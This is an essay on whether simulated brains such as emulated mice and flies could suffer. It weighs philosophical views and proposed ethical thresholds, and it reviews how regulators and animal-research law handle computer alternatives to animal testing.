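A brain has to keep its body alive by regulating heartbeat, temperature and energy supply. Hunger, nausea and panic seem closely tied to that work. Each neuron also has to burn fuel and repair itself to survive. In an interview for Alex O'Connor's *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, Seth says that some neurons interact directly with metabolism, so a complete simulation of the brain would have to simulate metabolism too.

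A modeller could add equations for metabolism. But Seth classes metabolism, like digestion, as a function that requires particular materials, so a simulated metabolism would be like Searle's simulated fire. If the emulated mouse ran out of simulated glucose, the computer would keep running and would lose nothing it needs to exist.

Seth presents this as a reason to doubt that machines could be conscious, but doesn't claim to have ruled it out. He accepts that life doesn't have to be based on carbon, and thinks artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more brain-like or lifelike. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. Every creature known to feel pain is alive and has a nervous system with a complicated organisation, so observing more animals won't reveal whether life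 or that organisation makes the difference.

If Seth is right, cultures of living human brain cells may deserve more concern than computer models among the alternatives to animal testing. The cells have a metabolism, which a supercomputer lacks, though being alive would not by itself make a culture conscious.

### Is "pain" a clear enough question?

In *Why You Can't Make a Computer That Feels Pain*, Dennett (1978) set out to answer the sceptics by working through the design of a program that would feel pain. He found an obstacle in the ordinary idea of pain, which includes beliefs that cannot all be true. Most people think that pain is awful by its nature and that nobody can be mistaken about being in pain. But some patients on morphine say they are still in pain and that it no longer bothers them. If pain has to be awful, these patients are mistaken about being in pain, so at least one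 of the two beliefs must be false.

Neither a program nor a human brain could have a state that meets both demands. Despite its title, Dennett's paper therefore gives no grounds for thinking that people suffer and computers can't. He expected a better theory of pain to replace the ordinary idea, and a robot might then have the states that theory describes. It may be more useful to ask separately whether a simulated patient has the sensation, the unpleasantness and the urge to make it stop.

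Brian Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, goes further and argues that some existing programs matter morally, though very slightly. He discusses programs that learn from reward and punishment, like the agent that learns to avoid a hot stove. The dopamine system in animal brains learns in a similar way, and this kind of learning is closely connected with how well an animal's life goes. Tomasik also thinks that sentience comes in degrees, because otherwise two completely unconscious parents would have had a conscious child at some point in evolution.

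Tomasik doesn't think one suggestive feature is enough to make a program noticeably sentient. A program could check a variable called "mood" and print "cry" if the value was "sad". In a sense it monitors its own state, but so does almost any software. He gives more weight to a system that has many of an animal's abilities and produces them by similar means.

Tomasik's argument that consciousness comes in degrees is plausible for animals, but it doesn't establish that the simplest learning programs have any, because something that varies by degree can still be completely absent. His fallback argument is stronger. Even people who think consciousness is either present or absent can't be certain that these programs lack it, so they should assign a small probability to the programs being conscious.

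### Detail and behaviour

The disagreement is easiest to see in particular systems:

| View | Exact mouse emulation on an ordinary computer | The same emulation on brain-like hardware | Agent that learns to avoid a stove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chalmers | Feels what the mouse would feel | Feels what the mouse would feel | No verdict from his argument |
| Searle | No pain | Pain only if the hardware has the brain's causal powers | No pain |
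| Integrated information theory | Little or no feeling | Possibly the mouse's pain | Little or no feeling on an ordinary computer |
| Seth | Pain very unlikely | Somewhat more plausible | Pain very unlikely |
| Tomasik | Very likely sentient to a significant degree | Very likely sentient to a significant degree | Perhaps sentient to a tiny degree |

If Chalmers is right, whether a model can feel pain depends on how detailed it is, and each missing feature that researchers add to a simulated fly or mouse brings it closer to feeling pain. If Searle, Seth or the supporters of integrated information theory are right, no amount of detail would make a program on an ordinary computer feel pain.

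Behaviour alone doesn't settle whether a simulated pain is felt, for either side of the debate. Searle admits that he would think a robot that behaved just like a person had a mind, but only until he learned that a program explained its behaviour. Chalmers accepts that a system using a giant table, which lists a response to every possible series of inputs, might behave like a person and have no mind. A simulated mouse could squeal convincingly when pinched by looking up the response in such a table. The simulated mouse cortex in Japan has no body, so it could not squeal whatever happened inside it.

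## At what point does more detail become morally dangerous?

Modellers can add detail to a simulated mouse by including more of its brain, modelling each neuron more finely or giving it a body that gets hungry, and there is no reason to expect all these changes to carry the same risk of suffering. Anyone who thinks Chalmers may be right that a simulated brain could be conscious needs to know which details matter. If Searle was right that no program can feel pain, no amount of detail would hurt the mouse. Seth would expect much the same, because he thinks consciousness depends on being alive, but neither of them has proved his view.

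### Kinds of detail

The most obvious measure of a simulation's detail is coverage, the share of the nervous system it includes, but it also matters which parts it includes. When a patient's brainstem, the stalk that joins the brain to the spinal cord, has permanently stopped working, doctors declare the patient dead even if much of the cortex survives. The philosopher Jonathan Birch explains in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024) that scientists disagree about why the brainstem matters. Some think feeling arises in its upper part, the midbrain, while others think it arises in the cortex and the brainstem only keeps the cortex active. On either view, a human cortex without a working brainstem feels nothing.

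A simulation can model each neuron as anything from a single point to a branching cell divided into thousands of compartments. Linssen and Koene (2025) note in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* that there is no established rule for how many compartments are enough. Some of this detail affects what an animal can do. Birch describes how a roundworm steers towards a smell with the help of a single neuron. One part of the neuron's axon tracks the position of the worm's head as it sweeps from side to side, another part tracks the strength of the smell, and the neuron combines the two. A point neuron can't do this because it has no separate parts.

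Small differences in neuromodulation can change how well a brain works. Linssen and Koene give the example of a gene that affects how the front of the brain breaks down dopamine. A common variant is associated with better working memory. For pain, the body's own opioids matter more. Morphine acts on the same receptors, so a model without them couldn't show how morphine works.

Learning lets one injury affect what happens later. A model whose connections never change might conceivably be hurt by a pinch, but it couldn't learn to dread the next one.

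A body lets a brain change the signals it receives by acting on the world. When a mouse steps on something sharp, it lifts its paw, the pressure stops, and the brain receives a different signal. Gizmodo argues that an emulated brain wouldn't work properly without an emulated body and surroundings, because a brain builds its picture of the world from the senses.

A model could do well on all these dimensions and still lack the circuits for the affective component of pain, its unpleasantness. Pain asymbolia, a rare effect of brain damage, illustrates what would be missing. People with this condition feel a pinprick and say it hurts, but it doesn't bother them. Some smile or laugh during the test and hold out a hand for more. The damage usually includes the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain. Since these patients can still say where the pain is and how strong it is, the brain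 seems to process location and intensity partly separately from unpleasantness.

Philosophers disagree about what the patients have lost. Some patients also don't flinch at a raised fist, so they may have stopped caring about threats to their bodies in general, not only about pain. If so, the relevant circuits would include whatever makes an animal care about its body.

Suppose researchers built a mouse emulation with everything except these circuits. Its tail would still flick away from a hot lamp, and its simulated neurons would still register where the heat was and how strong it was. But if the circuits do the same job in mice as in people, the mouse wouldn't find the heat unpleasant. *Neuroethics and Animals* (Shriver and John, 2021), a report on a workshop about animal research, describes a test that might show whether the unpleasantness was missing. In conditioned place aversion, an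 animal has a bad experience in one part of its enclosure, and researchers see whether it avoids that part afterwards. The avoidance appears to depend on brain regions crucial for the unpleasantness of pain, while the tail flick depends only on the spinal cord. An emulated mouse that flicked its tail but went straight back to the lamp would resemble a patient with asymbolia.

### Five possible thresholds

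Neuron count would be a poor threshold for requiring ethical review of a model, though laboratories and regulators would find it easy to apply and it fits the idea that complex networks deserve more concern than simple ones. One early simulation had 100 billion neurons, more than a human brain, but their connections were random, and the program generated each one when needed instead of storing it. Even in real brains, the number of neurons is an unreliable guide to consciousness. About four-fifths of a person's neurons are in the cerebellum, yet people born without one are conscious. A bee has only about a million neurons, and Birch thinks there is a realistic possibility that bees can feel. A threshold low enough to protect an emulated bee would also cover the random network.

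Another possible threshold is lifelike behaviour, which is how people usually judge whether an animal is in pain. In one experiment, goldfish had to risk an electric shock to reach food. Their choices depended on both how strong they expected the shock to be and how hungry they were. Birch treats this sort of trade-off as part of the evidence that fish may feel.

However, a program can display such behaviour because someone designed it to. Birch calls this the gaming problem. Once people settle on certain signs of sentience, a system or its designer may learn to produce them, so he would discount any sign that could have arisen this way. He would take the same signs, such as tending wounds, more seriously in virtual creatures that had evolved in a simulated world with no real animals to imitate.

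A behavioural threshold would also miss some suffering. Kate Bainbridge, whose case Birch describes, was unresponsive for about five months after brain inflammation, and her carers presumed she was unconscious. When she could communicate again, she reported that having her airway suctioned had been painful and frightening. A simulated brain that could not move or speak could also suffer without anyone noticing.

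Researchers could instead compare the model's internal dynamics with the animal's. Linssen and Koene list many measures for this, such as how often neurons fire, how the intervals between spikes vary, and how closely neurons synchronise their activity. These tests would expose a model that reproduces the animal's behaviour but not its internal dynamics. But plenty of brain activity involves no feeling, so an emulation of a mouse under general anaesthetic could match the original perfectly and presumably feel nothing.

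Partial matches are even harder to interpret. Birch describes an experiment in which Trujillo and colleagues grew cortical organoids, small pieces of human brain tissue made from stem cells, for ten months and recorded their electrical activity every week. They trained a statistical model to estimate the age of premature babies from recordings of their brain activity. When they gave it recordings from organoids more than 25 weeks old, it estimated the organoids' ages better than chance. Birch calls the result a wake-up call, but he doesn't think it shows that the organoids were equivalent to babies' brains. The organoids had no brainstem or blood supply.

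A poor match to the original wouldn't prove that a simulation is safe, either. Linssen and Koene warn that a cheap, inaccurate emulation of a person might be prone to mental disorders, including some that don't occur in nature. They assume throughout that emulations can have experiences. If so, a faulty copy of a contented mouse could be worse off than an accurate one.

The presence of affective circuits is a better threshold, because it concerns the part of pain that makes it bad. It would explain why a model of the spinal cord is less worrying than an equally detailed model of the insula. But a circuit on its own may do nothing morally important. We have no more reason to think that the two populations of neurons in Miller Neilan and colleagues' amygdala model feel anything than to think that two similar populations in a dish do. The threshold also relies on circuits that neurologists have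 identified in humans and other mammals. Insects have no insula, so a threshold based on the human brain would exclude every emulated insect, even if insects suffer.

The remaining candidate for a threshold is a closed loop in which a bad state drives the system to escape it, as when a burnt child looks for cold water. This threshold doesn't depend on a particular anatomy, so it could apply to a fly as well as to a person. But an artificial pancreas would meet it too. When a patient's glucose falls too low, the controller reduces the insulin until the glucose recovers, and it does the same for virtual patients in the diabetes simulator. Hardly anyone thinks the controller suffers while the glucose is low. The threshold can also miss some of the worst suffering, because a severely depressed man may have stopped trying to feel better even though his despair is just as bad.

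### Sandberg's rule

At the New York talk in 2013, according to Gizmodo, Sandberg suggested assuming that any emulated system could have the same mental processes as its original. This approach does not require a threshold of detail. His 2014 paper developed it into what he calls a principle of analogy. In the wording Ars Technica quotes, emulations "should be treated as the corresponding animal system absent countervailing evidence". An emulated mouse would therefore get the same protection as a laboratory mouse unless someone had good evidence that it felt less.

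He told Live Science that people will probably never agree on whether software can suffer and that there is no easy way to prove it. If he is right, requiring proof first would mean never protecting any emulation. The drawback of the rule is that researchers may have to protect some programs that feel nothing.

BioEdge reports Sandberg's discussion of a human emulation that becomes schizophrenic or anorexic. If it would be wrong to let a person in that condition die, it would be wrong to switch off the emulation. A psychiatric laboratory could then have to keep running a large number of emulated patients that no longer contribute to its research.

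Sandberg's principle is clear when a whole emulation can be compared with a whole animal, but much less clear for partial models, which are the only kind that exist for mammals. The Fugaku simulation of a mouse's cortex could correspond to at least three things: a healthy mouse, a mouse whose brainstem has been destroyed, or a sheet of living cortex in a dish. A healthy mouse can suffer, but the other two almost certainly can't. The principle doesn't determine which comparison is right.

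The exception for countervailing evidence doesn't settle the matter either. Sandberg's main example of such evidence is electrical activity unlike the animal's, but he doesn't say how different it has to be. Every current model has some activity of this kind. The simulated fly's brain, for example, is silent until someone stimulates it, which is good evidence that it isn't having a fly's experiences. Sandberg also told Ars Technica that an emulation having the equivalent of an epileptic seizure would probably not be conscious, but would already be closer to something worrying.

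The rule also repeats the faults of animal law. Laboratories face few restrictions on experiments with insects, so treating an emulated fly like a real one would give it almost no protection, even if it could suffer. Birch raises the same problem for a similar proposal about conscious AI, since matching the legal protection of rats achieves nothing where rats have none.

### Birch's sentience candidates

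Birch (2025), in *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, recommends replacing the question of whether a system is sentient with the more practical question of whether it is a sentience candidate, an investigation priority, or neither. A system is a sentience candidate if the evidence implies a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough for people to identify what might harm the system and design precautions. An investigation priority falls short of this standard, but further research could plausibly make it a candidate, and people are already doing things to it that might call for precautions if it were one.

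By this standard, all adult vertebrates and adult insects are sentience candidates, while roundworms and insect larvae are investigation priorities. Birch also counts a neuron-by-neuron emulation of a fly, fish or mouse as a candidate if it produces the same behaviour that made people take the original's sentience seriously. He accepts that sentience might depend on very small-scale processes that a modeller can leave out without changing the behaviour, but he thinks it would be wrong to risk assuming that the emulation isn't sentient. A complete emulation of a roundworm would not be a candidate, because the worm isn't one.

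So Birch and Sandberg agree about a complete emulated mouse. Birch says more about incomplete ones, drawing on a proposal he originally made for organoids. Under his "brainstem rule", an organoid becomes a sentience candidate if it has a working brainstem that regulates arousal and produces cycles of sleep and waking. An artificial substitute would also count if it registered the body's needs, identified the most urgent, coordinated the response and controlled arousal. Birch rejects size as a reason for dismissing organoids. He is not worried by small samples of cortex, because neuroscientists have worked with them for many years and nobody has suggested that they might be sentient.

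Birch wrote the brainstem rule for systems that already contain organised neural tissue, so it doesn't make a virtual pet a sentience candidate, even though the toy registers hunger, puts it ahead of play and goes to sleep at night. The software equivalent would be a detailed model of neurons together with a model of the brainstem that regulates them much as a real one does. A system could also become a candidate in other ways. Birch doesn't claim that a system without a brainstem is safe, and his list of candidates includes insects, which have nothing quite like a vertebrate brainstem.

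People still have to decide how to treat something once it counts as a sentience candidate. Birch wants panels of citizens to decide which precautions are proportionate, by asking whether each one is permissible in principle, adequate to the risk, no more restrictive than necessary and consistent with how society treats similar risks. For work that might create artificial candidates, he proposes licences tied to a code of practice. Researchers would have to explain to an independent panel why the work is worth the risk, publicly report at once any behaviour that would count as a sign of sentience in an animal, and disclose how many possible candidates they were creating.

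Birch also thinks that regulation should stay ahead of the technology, going further than today's systems alone would justify. This matters more for brain emulations than for most other software, because an emulation doesn't have to do anything impressive. An emulated mouse would fail every language test, and its makers might see it as a toy. In IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI—Not for the Reasons You Think*, he calls emulating an animal's nervous system the most obvious route to sentient AI.

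Birch's framework is the more useful of the two for current research because it can classify partial models and allows a response short of full protection. But it depends on judgements about what counts as a realistic possibility, and a panel that finds Searle convincing will judge a simulated brainstem very differently from one that finds Chalmers convincing.

### Does a useful model have to contain the suffering?

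There is an argument that medical research will give modellers a reason to cross any threshold for safe detail and move towards a perfect copy, which is Sandberg's ideal laboratory animal. A model is useful for studying a disorder only if it contains the disorder's mechanism. In chronic pain and depression, that mechanism includes whatever makes the condition bad to have, so a useful model of either will contain that too.

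The argument is right about some research. A company might want to know why a drug leaves the sensation of pain intact but stops it from bothering people. A model without affective circuits would have nothing for the drug to change. Sandberg suggests leaving out the pain signals, which would work for an emulated mouse in a study of heart disease but would ruin a study of painkillers. Linssen and Koene also expect models that reproduce a system's inner mechanisms to work better in situations that weren't used to build or adjust them. A drug that works in a new way is one such situation.

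But many medical questions can be answered without simulating the mechanism of suffering. The fentanyl model can time a patient's patches with a short formula for pain because fentanyl is an old drug with plenty of data, though the same formula couldn't predict the effect of a drug nobody has taken.

Many animal tests don't measure suffering. Shriver and John point out that common pain tests, including the tail flick and the hot plate, record reactions that the spinal cord can produce without the brain. To replace the tail-flick test, a simulation would need to predict how many seconds pass before the tail moves, and a good model of the spinal cord might be enough for that. Shriver and John also cite the observation that researchers can't convincingly detect sadness, guilt or delusions in animals. A program that only had to reproduce the results of existing animal tests for psychiatric drugs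 therefore wouldn't need to contain those states.

This reply works if the aim is to spare animals the tests they go through now, but it doesn't help much in finding better drugs. Shriver and John argue that tests of spinal reactions poorly predict which painkillers will help people, partly because patients mostly need relief from chronic pain and its unpleasantness. At the workshop they describe, the animal researcher Joseph Garner complained that too many scientists are "modeling the model" when they should be modelling the disease. A perfect simulation of the tail-flick test would spare the mice, but it would also be a model of the model, and it would be just as poor at predicting which painkillers help people.

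Even a study of a disease may need to simulate only part of its mechanism. A learning agent that keeps avoiding movement after its body has healed can model one theory of chronic pain without simulated neurons, neuromodulators or an insula. Researchers who want to know how a drug affects one type of cell in the amygdala can simulate those cells and leave out the rest of the brain.

The original argument is therefore too strong. A useful model has to include the part of the mechanism that researchers are asking about, in as much detail as their question requires. For depression and much chronic pain, researchers don't know which parts those are. This gives them a good scientific reason to copy everything and see what happens, but it also means they can't say which part to leave out to make the copy safe. The conflict between scientific value and moral risk is sharpest in whole-brain models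 of conditions that nobody understands.

### Rating five models

Zanichelli and colleagues rate brain models from 0 to 3 on each of their dimensions. The table below applies a similar scale to the kinds of detail that seem most relevant to suffering. A 0 means the model's makers report no such detail, 1 means a crude or very partial version, 2 a substantial one, and 3 something close to the living animal. The scores are rough judgements. The last column is a hypothetical whole-mouse emulation that has passed tests of both its neural activity and its behaviour.

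| | Diabetes simulator | Psychosis brain twin | Eon's fly | Fugaku mouse cortex | Validated whole-mouse emulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the nervous system | 0 | 2 (whole brain, as regional averages) | 2 (most of the brain, no nerve cord) | 1 (cortex only) | 3 |
| Detail of each neuron | 0 | 0 | 1 (identical point neurons) | 2 (branching neurons) | 3 |
| Neuromodulation | 0 | 1 (adjustable dopamine) | 0 | 0 | 3 |
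| Learning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Body that feeds signals back | 0 (a body, but no brain to receive its signals) | 0 | 1 (no injury signals) | 0 | 3 |
| Affective circuits | 0 | 1 (as regional averages) | 1 (wiring only) | 1 (cortical parts at most) | 3 |
| Is concern reasonable? | No | No | Not yet | Not yet | Yes |

Adding up the scores would be a mistake. The psychosis twin and the mouse cortex both total 4, though the twin has no neurons and the cortex has nearly ten million. Linssen and Koene make a related point about accuracy, that nobody knows whether doubling the number of compartments in each neuron improves a model as much as storing its numbers more precisely. More detail in the membranes of its cortical neurons would not give the Fugaku model a body to protect, so for suffering, a high score on one dimension may not make up for a zero on another.

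The diabetes simulator has no nervous system, so it can't suffer according to any theory that ties feeling to one. The psychosis twin models more of the brain, but it has no body and never learns, so nothing that happens in it could be a threat it tries to avoid.

The comparison with brain death is less reassuring for a simulated mouse cortex. A living cortex shuts down without a brainstem, but modellers can choose settings that make a simulated one produce the activity of an awake animal, as the Blue Brain Project did with part of a rat's cortex. If feeling arises in the cortex and the brainstem only switches it on, those settings might do the brainstem's job. The Fugaku model is still a weak candidate for feeling, because it has no senses and only approximate wiring, but its lack of a brainstem doesn't guarantee that it feels nothing.

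Eon's fly has the opposite strengths. Its wiring comes from a real animal that Birch considers a sentience candidate, and its brain and body affect each other. But it scores 0 for neuromodulation and learning, and nothing can injure it. Birch would also discount its lifelike movement as evidence, because much of it comes from the body controller. Although a later version would still have far fewer neurons than the Fugaku cortex, concern would become reasonable if it had injury signals, working neuromodulators and the ability to learn, and if it then began to protect a damaged leg or avoid places where it had been hurt without being trained to.

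An emulated mouse would deserve precautions well before it scored a 3 in every row. A model with a midbrain, a hypothalamus, affective circuits and a simulated body might get hungry, sleep, learn to fear a corner of its cage and stop eating when injured, even if most of its cortex were missing. Birch counts children born without most of their cortex as sentience candidates. On theories that locate feeling in the midbrain, such a model would contain the part that matters most. The case for ethical review would be stronger for this model than for the Fugaku simulation, even though it would look less impressive.

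Researchers are unlikely to build a brain model that combines arousal, affective circuits, injury signals and learning in one step. One team may add a hypothalamus to study appetite, another may add opioids to study addiction, and a third may switch on learning because the model predicts behaviour badly without it. Each change has an ordinary scientific justification, and the last may take only a few lines of code. If reviewers look at a project only once, when the team applies for funding or computer time, they could easily miss the combination. It would be safer to review a model whenever its makers add one of these features to a version that already has some of the others.

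## How far is simulation replacing animal experiments?

Computer models are replacing some animal tests without simulating animals. The models in regulators' plans mostly calculate how a drug spreads through the body or estimate whether it is toxic. The plans largely exclude experiments that would take a simulated brain to replace, such as studies of chronic pain and depression.

### The US plan

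The FDA's *Roadmap to Reducing Animal Testing in Preclinical Safety Studies*, published in April 2025, sets a goal of making animal studies "the exception rather than the norm" in safety testing within three to five years. The agency is starting with monoclonal antibodies, laboratory-made versions of the proteins the immune system uses to recognise its targets. Developing one typically takes 144 monkeys or other primates, at up to $50,000 each.

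Tests in monkeys can fail to predict how antibody drugs affect people. In 2006 six healthy volunteers took an antibody called TGN1412, which monkeys had tolerated at up to 500 times the dose. Within minutes all six had a severe immune reaction that led to organ failure, because the drug's target works differently in humans.

In December 2025 the FDA proposed letting companies skip six-month primate studies of antibodies if they combined a three-month study with a review of other evidence. In March 2026 it published draft guidance on validating new approach methodologies (NAMs). A company has to define the regulatory question its method answers, explain how the method relates to human biology, and show that the results are reliable and would help the agency reach a decision.

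In *Reducing Animal Testing in Nonclinical Studies* (April 2026), the FDA judged that it had achieved or exceeded all eight of its goals. It counted an open database of toxicity results as achieved, although only the database's foundation exists.

Simulation accounts for little of the progress in replacing animal experiments. The FDA's largest claimed saving, more than a million horseshoe crabs a year, comes from a manufactured substance that can replace the crabs' blood in tests for bacterial contamination of drugs. Most of the crabs survive the bleeding. The agency also expects to save hundreds of primates a year, mainly through shorter studies, with computer models as one possible source of supporting evidence. The first AI tool the FDA formally approved for drug development doesn't replace an animal test, because it helps pathologists score liver biopsies in human trials.

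The plan has continued since Marty Makary, the commissioner who launched it, resigned in May 2026. His acting successor, Kyle Diamantas, has also resigned, effective 4 December. *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper, 2026) reports that Sara Brenner will take over.

In September, the FDA (2026) issued a rule that would replace "animal tests" with "nonclinical tests" in its regulations. The rule wouldn't prohibit animal studies or change the standard of evidence. The public can comment until 7 December 2026, and the rule can take effect on 4 February 2027 at the earliest, according to the campaign group Rise for Animals (*FDA Wants to Drop “Animal” from Its Rules. Let’s Lock It In*, 2026). If the FDA receives significant objections, it would withdraw the rule and start a slower process.

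Congress may require the same change. A 2022 law, the FDA Modernization Act 2.0, removed the requirement to test new drugs on animals, but the FDA's regulations still referred to animal tests. The FDA Modernization Act 3.0 would give the agency a year to update them. The Senate passed the bill in December 2025, and the House passed a different version in July 2026. At the end of September, Rise for Animals noted that the two chambers still had to agree on one text before the bill could go to the president.

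### Britain and the European Union

The British government published its strategy for replacing animals in science in November 2025. Regulatory animal tests for skin irritation, eye irritation and skin allergy are to stop by the end of 2026, and mouse tests of Botox's strength by 2027. By 2030 the government wants fewer studies that track how a drug moves through the bodies of dogs and primates.

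The European Commission promised a roadmap in 2023, after more than 1.2 million people signed a petition against animal testing. The roadmap, which the Commission aimed to finish in early 2026, covers safety tests of chemicals but not basic research on animals.

Most of these British and European targets cover tests that concern the skin, the eye or how a chemical moves through the body. Replacing those tests doesn't require simulating what the animal experiences.

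### What the regulators' models calculate

The main computer method in the FDA's roadmap is physiologically based pharmacokinetic (PBPK) modelling. A PBPK model divides the body into organs joined by blood flow, much as the fentanyl model does, and calculates how much of a drug reaches each one. For an organ that doesn't break the drug down, a simplified equation is:

rate of change of drug in the organ = blood flow × (concentration in arriving blood − concentration in departing blood)

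Suppose one litre of blood passes through an organ every minute, arriving with 4 milligrams of the drug and leaving with 3, so the organ gains 1 milligram a minute. Repeating this calculation for every organ helps a company choose a first dose for human volunteers, and the FDA may then waive an animal study that would have served the same purpose. This kind of model treats the brain as a container that the drug flows into and out of.

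The FDA lists three other kinds of computer method:

- Machine-learning models estimate a new drug's effects from data on older drugs. One kind reads the sequence of an antibody's building blocks and predicts whether a patient's immune system will attack it.
- Quantitative systems pharmacology models simulate how a drug acts on networks of biological processes, such as inflammation in an autoimmune disease.
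- Off-target screening compares a drug with databases of human proteins to see whether it might bind to the wrong tissue.

The agency says the second kind provides a "virtual human" for what-if experiments, but a model of inflammation, like the diabetes simulator, does not simulate a whole person.

None of the methods on the list simulates a nervous system, and the FDA's first-year report doesn't mention any that does. No regulator appears to rely on a simulated brain to judge a drug. The case that these models could suffer is therefore as weak as it is for the fentanyl model, and regulators could use far more of them without creating a moral problem.

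Computer methods made up 49% of the alternatives to animal testing (NAMs) submitted to the FDA's drug centre over 15 years, and methods using cells or tissue made up 44%. These are shares of the alternatives, not of all safety tests, so they don't measure how much animal testing computers have replaced.

The FDA's list of NAMs includes studies on live, "phylogenetically lower" animals such as zebrafish and roundworms. An adult zebrafish is a vertebrate and, by Birch's standard, a sentience candidate. Replacing a rat with a zebrafish may reduce suffering, but the case that a zebrafish can suffer is much stronger than the case that any computer model on the list can.

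### What researchers use animals for

Laboratories in the EU and Norway used animals more than eight million times in 2022, according to the European Commission's statistics. Basic research was the largest category, and tests required by regulators made up less than a fifth. Roughly a tenth of all uses were rated "severe", the worst rating for animals that regain consciousness.

The Home Office counted about 2.6 million procedures on animals in Great Britain in 2024. A little under half involved breeding genetically altered animals, and most of the rest were experiments.

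The United States has no comparable total, because its official count leaves out most of the mice, rats and fish. Estimates exist for some species. *House Passes FDA Modernization Act 3.0* (2026), from the office of Congressman Vern Buchanan, puts the number of dogs at 50,000 a year, though Buchanan is a sponsor of the bill.

A plan that covers only required safety tests therefore does not affect most animal experiments. The FDA's draft guidance on NAMs also excludes drug discovery, when researchers look for promising compounds. Many of the experiments that depend most on an animal's brain and behaviour are part of drug discovery or basic research.

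To study nerve pain, for example, researchers may tie a thread around a rat's sciatic nerve, wait for the paw to become oversensitive, and find the lightest touch that makes the rat pull it away. As with the tail flick, a model of the spinal cord might be enough to predict the withdrawal, but not whether the rat will give up food to avoid being touched.

The forced swim test is a common experiment in depression research. A researcher puts a rat or mouse in a cylinder of water that it can't climb out of, then times how long it swims and how long it floats. Antidepressants tend to make the animal swim longer. Some researchers interpret floating as a form of despair. Critics think the animal has learned that it can't escape and is saving its energy.

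A simulation might replace the test in two ways. If a company only wants to know whether a new compound resembles existing antidepressants, a statistical model trained on old results might predict the swimming time without simulating a rat, so there would be nothing that could despair. If researchers want to know how inescapable stress changes the brain, they may need a model with a body, stress hormones and learning. That model would be much more worrying, because a good enough copy of the rat might be frightened of the water even if it floated only to save energy.

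Another option is to stop using an animal test without waiting for a simulation to replace it, as the Australian state of New South Wales did when it banned the forced swim test in 2024. Regulators don't require the test before they approve an antidepressant, so a ban need not delay a drug's approval.

Animal experiments in basic neuroscience are harder to give up or replace with simulations, because researchers are trying to find out how the brain works. A scientist can't learn from a model how a mouse remembers a maze unless someone has already built the relevant mechanism into it or copied the brain closely enough to include that mechanism.

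A few required safety tests also depend on the brain. International guidelines ask companies to check a new drug's effects on the nervous system, often by watching a rat's movements, coordination and reflexes. For drugs that act on the brain, researchers may also test whether rats will press a lever to get another dose, which would suggest that people might abuse the drug. To replace all conventional animal testing, as it eventually hopes to, the FDA will need alternatives to these tests too. Machine learning might predict some of the results from a drug's chemistry, at least for drugs that resemble existing ones.

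### Why computers can't yet replace animals

Many scientists who support NAMs doubt that they can replace animals altogether. In *Is This the End of Animal Testing?*, Thomasy quotes a 2024 report to the FDA's Science Board, which concluded that no current methods capture all the important hazards in every organ system. Alex Rubinsteyn, who uses machine learning to develop personalised cancer vaccines, told her that his field is full of models that miss the relevant biology. Tumour cells behave differently in a dish than in a body, where they have to attract a blood supply and deal with the immune system, so more data from dishes may not fix the models.

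Alternatives to animal experiments are most lacking where harm takes time to appear or involves the whole body. The FDA acknowledges that validated alternatives exist for skin allergy, for example, but not for chronic toxicity or harm to a developing foetus. *Experts say FDA's plan to reduce animal testing is already seeing success* (Craven, 2026) describes an academic assessment that is largely favourable to the plan but also lists cancer from long-term exposure and lasting organ damage among the areas with few alternatives. Testing a drug in a pregnant rat shows its effects on the placenta, hormones and growing organs all at once, even though researchers don't understand all the connections between them.

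The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Why can’t you replace animals with a computer?* argues more generally that people can't program biology they don't yet understand. It concludes that computers can't take over all biological research until there is nothing left to discover.

This is a strong argument against replacing *all* animal research, but it doesn't show that any particular experiment is irreplaceable. The diabetes simulator could replace animal trials of insulin treatments without a complete theory of human biology, because enough was known about glucose and insulin. The argument may also apply only partly to emulations. Shiu and colleagues copied a fly's wiring without knowing what most of it does, and the copy still made correct predictions about feeding. But their model required wiring data from a real fly.

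The FDA often points out that more than 90% of drugs that seem safe in animals never win approval. That is a good reason to want better tests, but it doesn't show that a computer simulation would have done better. It also doesn't show that animal tests are useless, since the figure leaves out dangerous drugs that animal tests ruled out before any human took them, and includes drugs that failed because they didn't work.

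For now, computers often reduce the number of animals used in a project but don't eliminate them. Joseph Wu, a heart researcher at Stanford, told Thomasy that his team used human cells, patient data and AI to find possible treatments for heart and blood-vessel disease, then tested the best candidates in mice. *FDA Releases Retrospective Report on Roadmap to Reduce Animal Testing* (Cobb, 2026), written for a federation of American biology societies, argues that the FDA's own supporting documents recognise a continuing need for animals. The federation represents many scientists who use animals, but the gaps that the FDA admits support the article's point.

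### What the law protects

European law could one day require researchers to experiment on a simulated mouse instead of a living one. Directive 2010/63/EU, which governs animal research, protects live vertebrates and cephalopods, such as octopuses. A simulated mouse, however detailed, isn't a live animal, so the directive doesn't protect it.

The directive creates two duties to replace animals. Article 4 requires researchers to use a scientifically satisfactory method without live animals "wherever possible". Article 13 is stricter: it forbids an animal procedure if EU legislation recognises a way to obtain the result without a live animal. An officially recognised simulation would therefore trigger Article 13, but a laboratory's own untested one wouldn't. Article 13 also leaves room for national laws that prohibit particular methods, which could matter if a country banned some simulations.

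If the EU recognised an emulated mouse as a substitute for living mice in a pain test, laboratories would have to use the emulation, and project reviewers would have no legal duty to ask whether it suffered. The directive also restricts experiments that cause severe, lasting pain that can't be relieved, but this limit wouldn't apply to the emulation, so researchers could lawfully do things to it that would be forbidden with a living mouse.

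When several procedures would answer the same question, the directive favours those involving animals with the lowest capacity for pain and distress. A method that uses no live animal falls outside this comparison, because the law rests on the assumption that such a method hurts no one.

British law is similar. The Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 protects living vertebrates other than humans and living cephalopods, and it requires researchers to use a satisfactory alternative wherever possible. Ministers can extend its protection by order to other invertebrates but not to software, so covering an emulated mouse would take a new Act of Parliament.

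The duty is weaker in the United States. Under the Animal Welfare Act's regulations, a researcher must *consider* alternatives to a painful procedure and explain why none is available. The Act excludes mice and rats bred for research, so it doesn't protect most living laboratory mice, and it doesn't protect simulated ones either. Federally funded health research follows a separate policy that covers all live vertebrates. Under its principles, researchers should consider mathematical models and computer simulation as ways to spare animals, but the principles don't address whether a simulation could itself be harmed.

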